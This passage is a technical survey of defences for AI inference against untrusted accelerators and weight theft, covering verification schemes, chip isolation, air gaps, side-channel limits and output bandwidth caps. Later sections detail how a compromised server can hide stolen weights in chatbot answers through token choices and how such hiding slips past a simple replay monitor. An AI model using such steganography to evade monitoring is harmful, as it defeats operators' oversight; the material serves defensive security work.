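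Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, keep attention on the trusted side and make the checks and masks cheaper to prepare. They use an error-correcting code, which adds redundant numbers to a result so that a single error affects many positions. The products of this code with the weights form a public table that anyone can compute and verify, so the check doesn't depend on a stored secret. The trusted side then compares a random combination of a few positions. If any error affects at least a fraction δ of the positions and the trusted side picks t of them, the chance of missing it is at most:

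(1 − δ)ᵗ + 1/(|F| − 1)

Here |F| is the number of values in the arithmetic, about two billion in their system. With δ = 10 percent and t = 200, the chance is about one in a billion. Slalom's prime p is too small for large language models, because a sum of 8,192 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 132 million, nearly eight times p.

Each mask is likewise a combination of a few columns from a public table. Those columns have already been multiplied by the weights, so removing the mask takes little work and avoids Slalom's compute-intensive preparation. The privacy depends on a cryptographic assumption, called learning parity with noise, that such combinations look random. Shortcuts of this kind are risky. Merbaum and colleagues also show that *Slalom at the Carnival*, an earlier scheme for deriving masks with little computation, can leak information about the input.

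In a test without masks, a laptop with an eight-core processor and no separate GPU checked an untrusted server's multiplications for Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters, at 7 to 15 tokens per second. Rounding to whole numbers made the model only 0.2 percent worse by a standard measure of how well it predicts text. This is good evidence that a slow processor can supervise a very large model, at least for one user at a time. With masks, the trusted side needed 19 to 27 milliseconds per token for a model with 72 billion parameters, excluding the time to prepare the masks. That test was for a data center with a trusted GPU next to the untrusted one, so a buyer who distrusts all GPUs would have to use something slower.

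For a large service, moving the data to the trusted processor may be harder than doing the arithmetic. In a model like Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers of width 8,192, the matrix products contain about 6.7 million numbers per token, or 27 megabytes at four bytes each. The earlier example of 1,000 users at 100 tokens per second each would produce 2.7 terabytes per second, which would fill about 40 PCIe 5.0 slots. Merbaum and colleagues compress the results, but an operator may still have to reserve these checks for requests that lead directly to an action.

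### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference replaces the constant exchange between the chip and a trusted processor with one file that anyone can check later. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights, and then writes the computation as equations between whole numbers. Random challenges combine these into a few equations, much as r reduces a matrix product to a few numbers, and the prover shows that the combined equations hold. A proof is succinct if it is short and quick to check, and zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the secret data.

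General proofs long required too much computation for this purpose. Tramèr and Boneh rejected the method by Wahby and colleagues because it is worthwhile only if the untrusted chip's technology is more than two decades ahead of the trusted chip's. The computation required has since fallen sharply. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU in 92.5 seconds, or about 23 milliseconds per token, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving took 50 times as long as inference with Solberg's own software and about 90 times as long as inference with a faster, widely used program. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core.

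Sable also changes the model. Solberg replaced all floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic to make every step exact, and the modified model's most likely token matched the original's at only 86.3 percent of positions. Merbaum and colleagues' design loses much less accuracy because its trusted processor converts values back to floating point between multiplications.

Anthropic released FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 GPU handles about 110 tokens of Llama 4 per second, using 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. Most of those tokens are in the prompt. According to Solberg, each proof by default checks only one new token after a 1,024-token window, and a batch of 24 proofs took 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds per checked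 token. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that FlashProve doesn't cover random sampling and that proof times might leak information about the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights from the person who checks the proof, but not from the accelerator, which needs the weights and the prompt to generate the proof. They therefore protect only integrity against a Trojan. They may make leaks easier, because a Trojan could hide data in the proof, and a FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes, while a 500-token answer is about one kilobyte. An operator who uses proofs should check them inside the facility and not send them out with the answers.

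### Commitments and spot checks

In a method that takes less computation, the server commits to its intermediate results and the verifier checks only some of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Merkle tree. The server hashes its results, then repeatedly hashes groups of hashes until one remains. It can't change a result afterward without changing that last hash. The verifier then requests the values along randomly chosen paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, this cut the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

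*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hashes with polynomials that preserve the arrangement of the data in layers and other dimensions. The verifier, which needs no GPU, ranks the layers by importance and checks a selection. On LLaMA2, this added 0.97 percent to the server's time, and the verifier needed 0.12 percent of the inference time.

The low overhead comes with a weaker guarantee. A commitment proves that the server hasn't changed a number since committing to it, but not that the number was correct, and Baser and colleagues acknowledge that commitment checks alone do not establish provenance. If a Trojan corrupts one of 80 layers and the verifier checks eight at random, the verifier misses the corrupted layer 90 percent of the time. Spot checks are therefore better suited to finding a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model, which changes nearly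 every layer, than a Trojan that changes one number. Commitments also leave inputs and weights visible to the chip.

### Encrypted and divided computation

Homomorphic encryption lets a chip calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the key's owner can read. The chip cannot read the inputs, or the weights if their owner encrypts them too. Slalom's masks provide similar protection with far less computation, but only for linear steps. Secret sharing, the method behind Myst, spreads the data over several chips, ideally from different makers. Neither homomorphic encryption nor secret sharing guarantees by itself that the result is correct.

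Secret sharing and fully homomorphic encryption both add heavy overhead. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of secret sharing's overhead to communication. In 2023, the secret-sharing system PUMA took about five minutes per token with a seven-billion-parameter model. Merbaum and colleagues wrote in 2026 that fully homomorphic encryption can still require orders of magnitude more resources than the original computation.

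MOSAIC, a recent system, hides both inputs and weights from three untrusted GPUs while a trusted processor does the nonlinear steps. It is much faster than these general methods, but it adds a little noise to the results and doesn't check that they are correct.

The table shows what each method protects against a malicious accelerator:

| Method | Integrity | Inputs | Weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
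| Checks by Merbaum and colleagues | Yes | No | No | 67–143 ms per token on a laptop (400 billion parameters) |
| The same with masks | Yes | Yes | No | 19–27 ms of trusted-side time per token (72 billion), plus preparing masks |
| MOSAIC | No | Yes | Yes | 43 ms of trusted-side time per token (72 billion) |
| Sable | Yes | No | No | 23 ms per token on a GPU (32 billion) |
| FlashProve | Yes | No | No | About 9 seconds per checked token on a GPU (400 billion) |
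| TensorCommitments | In part | No | No | 0.97% more server time |
| Homomorphic encryption | Not by itself | Yes | If encrypted | Orders of magnitude more than ordinary inference |
| Secret sharing | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, unless chips collude | High, much of it for communication |

A trusted processor could simplify secret sharing by doing the nonlinear steps itself, so that the chips only multiply and never exchange messages. Two chips are enough to hide just the inputs. One receives x + m, the other receives m, and the trusted processor subtracts the second result from the first. This also removes the preparation that slowed Slalom.

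Hiding the weights as well takes more chips. The product (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) has four terms, and four chips could each compute one while receiving only one share of the weights and one of the input. Freivalds' test would work on each chip's result. But any two chips could together recover the weights, the input or both, so the operator would need four makers whose chips have no Trojan in common. This is hard to arrange when competitors share a foundry.

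## Protecting confidentiality by isolating the chip

Hiding a large model's weights from the accelerator is slow or requires chips from several makers that have no Trojan in common, so most operators will have to give the chip readable weights. But stolen weights are useless to an attacker until they leave the building. The operator can protect them by closing every path out, or by limiting each path's capacity so that it can't carry a model.

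| Path | Where the data could go next | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Software on the host, then any device the host controls | Limit the addresses the accelerator can reach |
| Links between accelerators | Another accelerator with a better way out | Keep all linked chips inside one perimeter |
| Network card | The network, sometimes without passing through the host | Leave only one guarded exit |
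| Management controller | The administrators' network | Separate or disconnect that network |
| Radio | A receiver nearby | Metal enclosure, added noise |
| Power line | A receiver on the same circuit | Filters, added noise |
| Sound and vibration | A sensor in the building or on a pipe | Gaps and damping |

The digital paths are the most dangerous because they are fast and can reach anywhere in the world. A model with 100 billion weights of one byte each is 800 billion bits, which a 100-gigabit network card can send in eight seconds. An attacker who uses radio, power lines or sound also needs a receiver nearby. Data can also leak through the service's legitimate answers, and the operator can limit this but not prevent it entirely.

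### Limiting which memory the chip can reach

An accelerator reads and writes host memory directly. The IOMMU (input–output memory management unit), a circuit usually built into the host processor, restricts this access. The operating system gives it a table of the memory pages that each device may use. Suppose the accelerator's table lists pages 40 to 49. If the accelerator requests page 45, the IOMMU finds the entry and allows the access. If it requests page 700, which may contain the network software's data, the IOMMU blocks the request and can report it.

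The IOMMU has to be switched on, and often it isn't. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* quotes a report on two research teams that gained full control of the host's memory through a GPU. Their attacks worked only with the IOMMU disabled, which is the default, according to the report.

Two PCIe features can also undermine the IOMMU's protection. One lets a device look up addresses in advance and mark its requests as already translated, and the IOMMU normally lets such requests through. The other lets devices exchange data directly, and AI servers often use it so that the network card can read the accelerator's memory without going through the host. An operator who distrusts the accelerator should turn off both, although this slows the system somewhat.

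Even a correctly configured IOMMU restricts only where a device can write and doesn't check the data it writes. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) exploited this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. The attack started with an ordinary program on the GPU and used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighboring rows, to take over the GPU's own memory. It then altered data in host memory that the GPU is allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver uses without sufficient checks. This gave the attacker complete control of the host with the IOMMU on.

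The Rowhammer step worked with error correction switched off, and Lin and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated it on server GPUs with HBM. A Trojan may not need that step, because it could control the GPU's memory from the start, so the weakness in the driver is the more relevant finding. A driver would have to treat everything the accelerator writes as possibly hostile, and NVIDIA's driver is far too large for a buyer to check whether it does.

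In smaller devices, the limits on an accelerator can be much looser. *Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026) examined seven accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, made for edge devices such as cameras and industrial computers. It looked for confused deputy attacks, in which a program gets a more privileged component, here the accelerator, to do something the program itself is not allowed to do. The attack was feasible on six of the seven. The paper estimates that this affects more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices.

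Danduri explained the cause in an earlier talk, also called *Speed Kills*. On the main processor, each program has its own table of permitted memory. The accelerator had a single table for all programs and no record of which program had sent a command. For speed, the designers had also given the accelerator access to entire regions of memory.

These accelerators had no Trojans but ran a malicious program. A Trojan in one of them would have at least the same access without needing such a program. Danduri and Machiry propose checking memory accesses on demand, which slowed the accelerator by about 15 percent in a simulation. In one version from the earlier talk, the accelerator requests permission from the host before each access. This would stop a malicious program, but a Trojan could skip the request, so a defense against Trojans needs a check outside the accelerator.

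### Guards around the accelerator

Pauls and colleagues' communication units are such a check: they block every transfer the operating system has not approved. They belong to a platform called M3, which divides a chip into tiles and gives each tile its own unit. Pauls and colleagues laid out a version with 11 tiles. Five contain a processor or an accelerator with some memory of its own, and the other six connect these to external memory, other devices and other chips. The core of the operating system runs on a separate tile, so it doesn't share memory with an accelerator. In the accelerator's tile, a small processor passes on commands, and the accelerator can use only the parts of the tile's memory assigned to it. The operating system can withdraw its approval when a task is finished.

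M3 is useful for a company that designs its own chip and licenses an accelerator from someone else. It can't help the buyer of a finished GPU, since the communication unit has to be built into the chip next to the accelerator. The accelerator in the test also performs only 32 billion operations per second, compared with more than a quadrillion for a data-center GPU.

A buyer of finished accelerators needs a separate device to isolate them. In *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues designed one for accelerators without confidential computing of their own. Their security controller shares a container with the accelerators, and sensors detect attempts to open the container. When a job starts, the controller records which accelerators are assigned to it. A protected program on a host processor then sends encrypted data, which the controller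 decrypts and places in a buffer reserved for one accelerator. Results return the same way, and the controller encrypts them before they leave the container. Two accelerators can exchange data only if they are assigned to the same job. When the job ends, the controller resets its accelerators.

The controller slowed typical cloud workloads by 1.5 to 5 percent on average. It takes up only 0.46 square millimeters in a 28-nanometer process, so an older factory could make it.

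Dhar and colleagues exclude hardware Trojans and side channels from their threat model. They want to protect the accelerator's data from the cloud company, not the rest of the system from the accelerator. But because the controller is the accelerator's only data connection, the same wiring would also prevent a Trojan from reaching host memory, the network card or another customer's accelerator.

The chip could still put stolen weights in the results buffer, and the controller would encrypt them and deliver them to the host. To stop this, the controller would have to check the format and size of every result. This design would probably also work poorly with a large language model. The AI tests used image networks, but accelerators that share a language model exchange far more data, all of which would have to pass through the controller's buffers. It may be more practical to put all the accelerators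 that share a model behind one guard and let them communicate freely with each other.

### The chips next to the accelerator

Many AI servers also contain a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that handles network traffic and security tasks for the host. NVIDIA describes its BlueField DPUs as a security layer that keeps working when the host is compromised, and includes one in every computing and storage unit of its Vera Rubin systems. The DPU is useful against a hacker who has taken over the host, but less useful against a Trojan in an NVIDIA GPU, because it comes from the same company and is far too complex for a buyer to verify.

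A DPU can also give an attacker a way into the server. In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated tampering with model weights by going through a DPU. Scripps News reports that if certain security settings are off, an attacker with this access can read and change code and data in the machine's memory, and that the attack takes less than a minute.

Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, agreed with Nvidia that the method is not fundamentally new, but saw no reason to doubt the results. In a separate talk, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Stas Lyakhov presented a way to bypass the startup check on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU and then attack the host's memory. These attacks exploited weaknesses in the software and settings of genuine chips, not hardware Trojans. A defender worried about Trojans still needs to place the same restrictions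 on any neighboring chip with direct memory access as on the accelerator.

The management controller poses a similar problem. It can install firmware even when the server is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in such a controller's firmware and wrote nine working exploits. A Trojan that reached the controller over the management wires might use such a flaw to send data out over the administrators' network.

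The operator can put the controllers on a network with no route to the outside. A stricter option is to unplug them during normal operation and have technicians connect at the machine when necessary. The operator then can't restart servers remotely, so it needs more spare servers or more staff on site.

### Air gaps and data diodes

An air gap means that no cable or wireless link connects the protected machines to outside networks. Thiergart and colleagues require one around the network on which a company develops and runs its most sensitive models. This network can still include several buildings joined by encrypted links. Within it, the machines that handle weights form smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Enclaves may not connect directly to one another, and any transfer above a set limit must be carried on an encrypted disk.

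People can carry data across an air gap. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, probably reached computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant on a USB stick. Data can also leave this way, because a compromised server in an AI facility could hide model weights on a disk that is later taken out. Encrypting the disk protects the weights from someone who steals it in transit, but not from an accomplice at the destination who has the key.

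An air gap also rules out a public chatbot, because prompts and answers would have to cross the gap. It suits a company that uses a model only for internal research.

If data only needs to travel in one direction, the operator can use a data diode. The usual design has a light source on one side, a light sensor on the other and a single optical fiber between them. The receiving side has no light source, so neither a hacker nor a Trojan can reverse the flow by changing software.

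The diode must point inward to keep the weights secret, so that documents and updates can enter but nothing can leave. Power plants often point diodes outward, to send out measurements while blocking an attacker's commands. An outward diode alone around an AI server would block prompts but let the weights out.

Ordinary network protocols don't work across a diode because they need the recipient to acknowledge which packets have arrived, so that the sender can repeat the missing ones. Operators solve this with a relay computer on each side. The outer relay sends the acknowledgements itself, so the original sender can still use an ordinary protocol. It then numbers the packets and sends them through the diode without waiting for a reply. The inner relay puts them in order, compares the file's hash with the expected one and passes the file on.

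Since the inner relay can't request a missing packet, the outer one has to send extra data from the start. Suppose a file consists of a million packets and the link loses one packet in a thousand at random:

| Copies of each packet | Packets missing on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 |

With three copies, about 999 files in 1,000 arrive complete. Error-correcting codes achieve the same with much less extra traffic. If a file is still incomplete, somebody inside can phone and ask for it to be resent.

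Even if only acknowledgements can leave, a compromised machine inside could encode data in their timing. If it sends 1,000 acknowledgements per second and makes each one slightly early or late, it can leak up to 1,000 bits per second. In 1993 Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed the Pump, a relay that sends acknowledgements at partly random times. This makes the leak much slower but doesn't eliminate it.

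Updates enter through the inward diode like any other file. Staff download an update on an outside machine, check the vendor's signature and send it through. A machine inside checks the signature again before installing the update. The operator needs complete offline packages, because an installer that contacts the vendor for a license or a missing component will fail. Error reports can't go to the vendor automatically, so engineers may have to reproduce a fault on a machine outside. For data that models will read, Thiergart and colleagues also require a physically separate staging area, where software screens the data for malicious content and people review anything suspicious.

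A data diode doesn't stop a trigger hidden in an update or a prompt. A Trojan in the chip can still halt it or falsify results, although it can't send anything back through the diode.

A service with outside users needs a second diode, pointing outward, to send answers out. Together the two diodes allow traffic both ways, so the system no longer has an air gap. But each direction has its own hardware, and the operator can put the guard for outgoing data at the only place where data leaves.

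### Radio, power lines and sound

Even if the operator controls every cable, a Trojan might still send signals through air, metal or water. Chips emit faint radio waves when they run. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues) uses these emissions to recover the inputs of Google's Coral Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator with no known Trojan. The attack requires physical access, which is much harder to get in a data center, but a Trojan could be designed to emit a stronger signal.

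An operator can't be sure of finding every such signal, but can limit how much data it carries. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest possible rate for a noisy channel:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the rate in bits per second, and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the signal uses, in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal power divided by the noise power at the receiver. Shielding and filters weaken the signal, and a noise generator adds noise. Engineers measure these changes in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power.

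Suppose a hidden transmitter uses a bandwidth of one gigahertz and its signal reaches the receiver exactly as strong as the noise. The SNR is 1, so the limit is 10⁹ × log₂ 2, or a billion bits per second. At that rate, the model with 100 billion weights would be gone in about 13 minutes. The operator now adds an enclosure that weakens the signal by a factor of 10,000 (40 dB) and a generator that makes the noise 160 times as strong (22 dB). The SNR falls to 1 in 1.6 million:

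C = 10⁹ × log₂(1 + 1/1,600,000) ≈ 900 bits per second

Copying the model would now take about 28 years. The operator would need another 30 dB of protection against a transmitter whose signal started out 1,000 times as strong as the noise.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) applies this approach to a whole AI cluster. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) is an American nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The study, based on three weeks of research, examines how inspectors could verify compliance with an international agreement in a data center whose owner may cheat. The goal is to limit hidden channels to a few thousand bits per second, because eliminating them would be far more expensive.

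The proposed design guards against radio signals by surrounding a group of eight racks with sheet metal and generating radio noise inside. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 dB over a wide range of frequencies, but AI racks need large openings for air, power and optical fibers. MIRI therefore suggests cheaper enclosures with bent ducts and relies on the noise to mask the signals that still escape. The noise has to be unpredictable so that an attacker can't subtract it. The operator knows exactly what the generator produces, so they can remove the noise from their own measurements and listen for hidden signals while the generator is running.

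Power lines are harder to block because a filter has to let the electricity through. According to MIRI, commercial filters typically also let through a range of low frequencies. With a bandwidth of 10,000 hertz and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, one cable could carry about 67,000 bits per second. The eight racks have 64 such cables, which together could carry 4.3 million bits per second, enough to copy the example model in just over two days. Filters alone are therefore not enough. If noise is added until it is 1,000 times as strong as the signal, the limit falls to about 14 bits per second per cable, or roughly 900 for all 64.

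Sound travels poorly from air into metal, so the enclosure also blocks most ultrasound. Vibrations can spread through racks and floors, but the operator can prevent this with gaps between racks and damping underneath them. Cooling water can carry both sound and electrical signals. MIRI's solution is to let the water fall through air into a tank, which breaks the continuous column of water.

MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks at $4 million each. The estimate excludes guards and inspections, which might cost more than the enclosure. The price of power filters in large quantities is especially uncertain. The design is untested, and the author recommends building a prototype and trying to defeat it.

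Thiergart and colleagues take a more conventional approach based on government rules for rooms that hold secret information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and windows and wireless devices are forbidden. The room has radio shielding and its own power conditioning, and the racks that handle weights also have shielded enclosures. Cables from a weight enclave to another building run through hardened, alarmed conduits even if the traffic is encrypted. A company would have to plan most of this before construction, whereas MIRI's design is meant for existing data centers.

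MIRI's conclusions don't fully apply to an operator who fears a Trojan. A government that secretly violates an agreement loses if inspectors catch it once, but a thief who already has the weights may not care about being caught. In other ways the operator's task is easier, because the building's owner is on the operator's side and can open any rack at any time.

The rate limit also protects only large secrets. At 900 bits per second, a 500-token prompt would leak in about ten seconds and a 256-bit encryption key in less than a third of a second. If an attacker has already copied the encrypted weights from a storage server, the Trojan only has to send the key. The operator should therefore guard encrypted copies of the weights almost as strictly as unencrypted ones.

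## Limiting what the answers can carry out

An operator can block cables, radio and sound, but a chatbot has to send answers to its users, and one of those users may be working with the attacker. A compromised server can hide stolen data in ordinary answers to that user. The two main defenses are a hardware cap on how much data leaves the building and a trusted server that recomputes answers to check that nothing has changed them.

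### How an ordinary answer can hide data

A compromised server could send the weights as long strings of numbers, but a basic filter would catch this. Steganography, hiding a message in something that looks innocent, is harder to stop. Suppose a model gives "rose" and "grew" almost the same probability of being the next word. The server can choose "rose" to send a 0 and "grew" to send a 1. The answer reads normally, and an accomplice who knows the rule recovers the bit. A Trojan in the accelerator could do this by slightly changing the scores that determine which word comes next.

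Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that English text can hide up to 5 bits per word, roughly a tenth of the text's size. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 proof that, if ordinary cryptography works at all, an attacker can in principle hide messages so well that no practical test of the text alone would find them, so reading the answers more carefully doesn't solve the problem.

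### A cap on outbound bandwidth

A cap on outgoing data can limit the theft of model weights even if nobody detects it. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Each company sets its own limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The rule assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs. If they aren't, the company has to use other controls.

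The device can be simple, such as an old serial link that physically can't exceed 10,000 bits per second, or a counter that gains 10,000 credits per second, up to a maximum, and loses one for every bit that leaves. The counter allows short bursts but holds the long-term average to 10,000 bits per second.

A model of one terabyte (TB) is 8 trillion bits. At one megabit per second, copying it takes 8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or 93 days. The table compares this with other secrets, assuming that the attacker can use the whole link:

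| What leaks | Size in bits | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB model | 8 trillion | 93 days | 25 years |
| The same model, compressed 16-fold | 500 billion | 6 days | 19 months |
| One-page summary of a document | 24,000 | 0.02 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 500-token prompt | 8,500 | 0.009 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 0.0003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

A cap protects only large secrets, as do the limits on radio and power lines. Any link slow enough to keep a single page from leaking within a year would be too slow for the service.

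The cap has to apply to the whole facility. If 100 servers each have their own link of 10 kilobits per second, each can send a different hundredth of the model, and the thief has all of it after 93 days instead of 25 years.

A strict cap also limits the number of users. In the earlier example, each user receives 100 tokens per second at 17 bits each, so a link of 10 kilobits per second can serve only about six people at a time. This may be acceptable in an SL5 facility, where a company uses its model internally. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers or sending only an experiment plan for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out.

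Public services can use looser caps. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists outbound bandwidth controls among the measures that protect its model weights from non-state attackers. Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that these controls are meant to prevent theft of the entire set of weights.

### Weights and answers can both shrink

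A thief can compress the weights before sending them. The thief can compress them more heavily than a company that needs the model to run well immediately, because extra training can repair the damage later. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about 14-fold. After retraining, it scored 54.9 percent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. At about 28-fold compression, it scored 48.4 percent, while guessing would give about 25.

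It is less clear how well this works for large models. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 11-fold compression, although it received much less retraining. Brown and colleagues expect larger models to compress better, but for their largest model they measured only weight errors, not answer quality. An operator should still set the cap on the assumption that the model can be compressed, because compression methods will probably improve.

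The type of output matters even more. Brown and colleagues calculate the time to steal a model as:

T = M·c/(E·N·s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can hide data. With their assumptions of 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 accounts and s = 0.1, the formula gives:

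| What each user receives per day | Full model | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

An operator who offers speech or video can tightly cap the large model's output and let it send only text to separate machines, which do the conversion. These machines never hold the large model's weights.

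Answers can also be compressed, which lets the operator lower the cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a small language model predicted each next token, and the sender transmitted only the information needed to correct the predictions. With versions of the small model adapted to different topics, this method compressed real chatbot answers to about 9 percent of their original size. At that ratio, a link of 10 kilobits per second could serve about 65 people instead of six. But the receiver has to run the same small model and get exactly the same predictions, so a single rounding difference can garble the rest of the answer.

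Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also propose a design in which the strongest model never sends text. A weaker model outside the cap drafts an answer and asks yes-or-no questions about it, and the strong model answers each question with one bit. Depending on the test, ten such bits let Claude Haiku correct between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that it had failed and the stronger Claude Opus had solved. These results are probably optimistic, because the model answering the questions had the correct solution for reference. On most of the tests, Haiku also did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from rechecking its work, not from Opus.

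Brown and colleagues tested other ways to hinder a slow theft of model weights. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 percent. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, but a standard matrix calculation undid much of the rearrangement. A hidden watermark in the weights survived further training and could show when and where a thief copied them, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

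### How replay limits hidden data

A cap counts bits without looking at what they mean. Replay on a trusted server can reduce how many of those bits are available for stolen data. Rinberg and colleagues analyze this as a game between an attacker and a checker, which they call the warden:

1. The attacker controls the inference server and has an accomplice outside. The two can agree on any code in advance.
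2. The server receives n random bits, which stand for the weights, and a prompt with the seed for the sampler's random choices.
3. The server writes an answer. The warden, which knows the prompt and the seed, accepts or rejects it.
4. If the warden accepts the answer, the accomplice tries to reconstruct all n bits from it. The attacker wins if every bit is right.

If the warden would accept S different answers to that prompt and seed, the accomplice can tell at most S messages apart, so the attacker wins with probability at most S/2ⁿ. An accepted answer therefore carries at most log₂ S bits, which is zero if the warden would accept only one answer.

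S is enormous if the trusted server does not know the seed, because the sampler may choose any plausible token. If the server knows the seed, it can calculate which token the sampler should have chosen, as in the shared-seed comparison described earlier. The attacker can then alter the choice only at near ties, where rounding differences make even honest servers disagree.

Rinberg and colleagues found such near ties at about 2 percent of positions. A 500-token answer has about ten positions with two acceptable tokens, which makes 2¹⁰ acceptable answers. By choosing among them, the attacker can hide ten bits, or 0.02 bits per token. This figure assumes that the accomplice doesn't know the seed and that the server can't try many answers before choosing one. An attacker might also find prompts that produce more near ties than usual.

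The attacker must not be able to choose the seed. A server that can try 1,024 seeds gets 1,024 correctly computed answers and can send the one that happens to encode the ten bits the attacker wants to leak. Replay would not detect the leak because the answer matches its seed. A separate trusted machine should supply the seeds, limit retries and keep a log that nobody can alter. It should also block any answer that doesn't belong to a logged request.

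### What the tests found

Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot users. Their warden labels a token "safe" if rounding could easily explain it. It labels any other token "suspicious" if it is among the model's top few choices, such as the top eight, and "dangerous" if it isn't. For each position, they counted the tokens an attacker could use and converted the count into bits, so eight choices can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

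An unchecked output token can carry about 16 bits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of that capacity, or about 0.08 bits per token, so stealing the model would take more than 200 times as long as it would without checking.

In the paper's example, a service running a 1 TB model sends "1000Gb" per day, and replay extends the time needed to steal the model from about one day to more than 200. The one-day figure is correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes. It normally means gigabits, and at 1,000 gigabits per day the theft would take eight days even without replay.

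The other inconsistency matters more to an operator. The abstract puts the false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1 percent of tokens), while the introduction puts it at 10⁻² percent (0.01 percent). At a rate of 1 percent, 99 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm; at 0.01 percent, about 5 percent would. The paper's charts show the rate in percent, so the lower figure is probably the intended one.

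### Combining evidence from many answers

Even the lower rate is too high for an operator who wants to shut down a server at the first alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested this rule on four models. The rule raised an alarm in at least 98 percent of honest runs of 250 answers. For one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 250 answers contained about 70,000 tokens, so a rate of 0.01 percent per token would produce about seven false alarms.

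The same rule missed every attack by a server that didn't know the seed. These attacks used only words near the top of the model's ranking, so the warden classed their tokens as suspicious but never as dangerous. They hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, more than the 0.08-bit limit given by Rinberg and colleagues. The limit therefore seems to hold only if the operator also acts when the number of suspicious tokens is unusual.

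Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a running score that combines weak evidence from many answers. They first use honest answers to estimate how often an answer contains a mismatch that is hard to explain by rounding. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by:

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is the highest plausible rate of mismatches from an honest server, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. For an honest server, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. Four mismatches in a row would raise it from 1 to about 915. The real monitor averages seven such scores, for mismatches of different sizes, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. An honest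 server has at most a 1 percent chance of triggering the alarm, however long it runs.

This monitor caught every attack by a server that didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A server that knows the seed can change only words that are nearly tied, which is much harder to detect:

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
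|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
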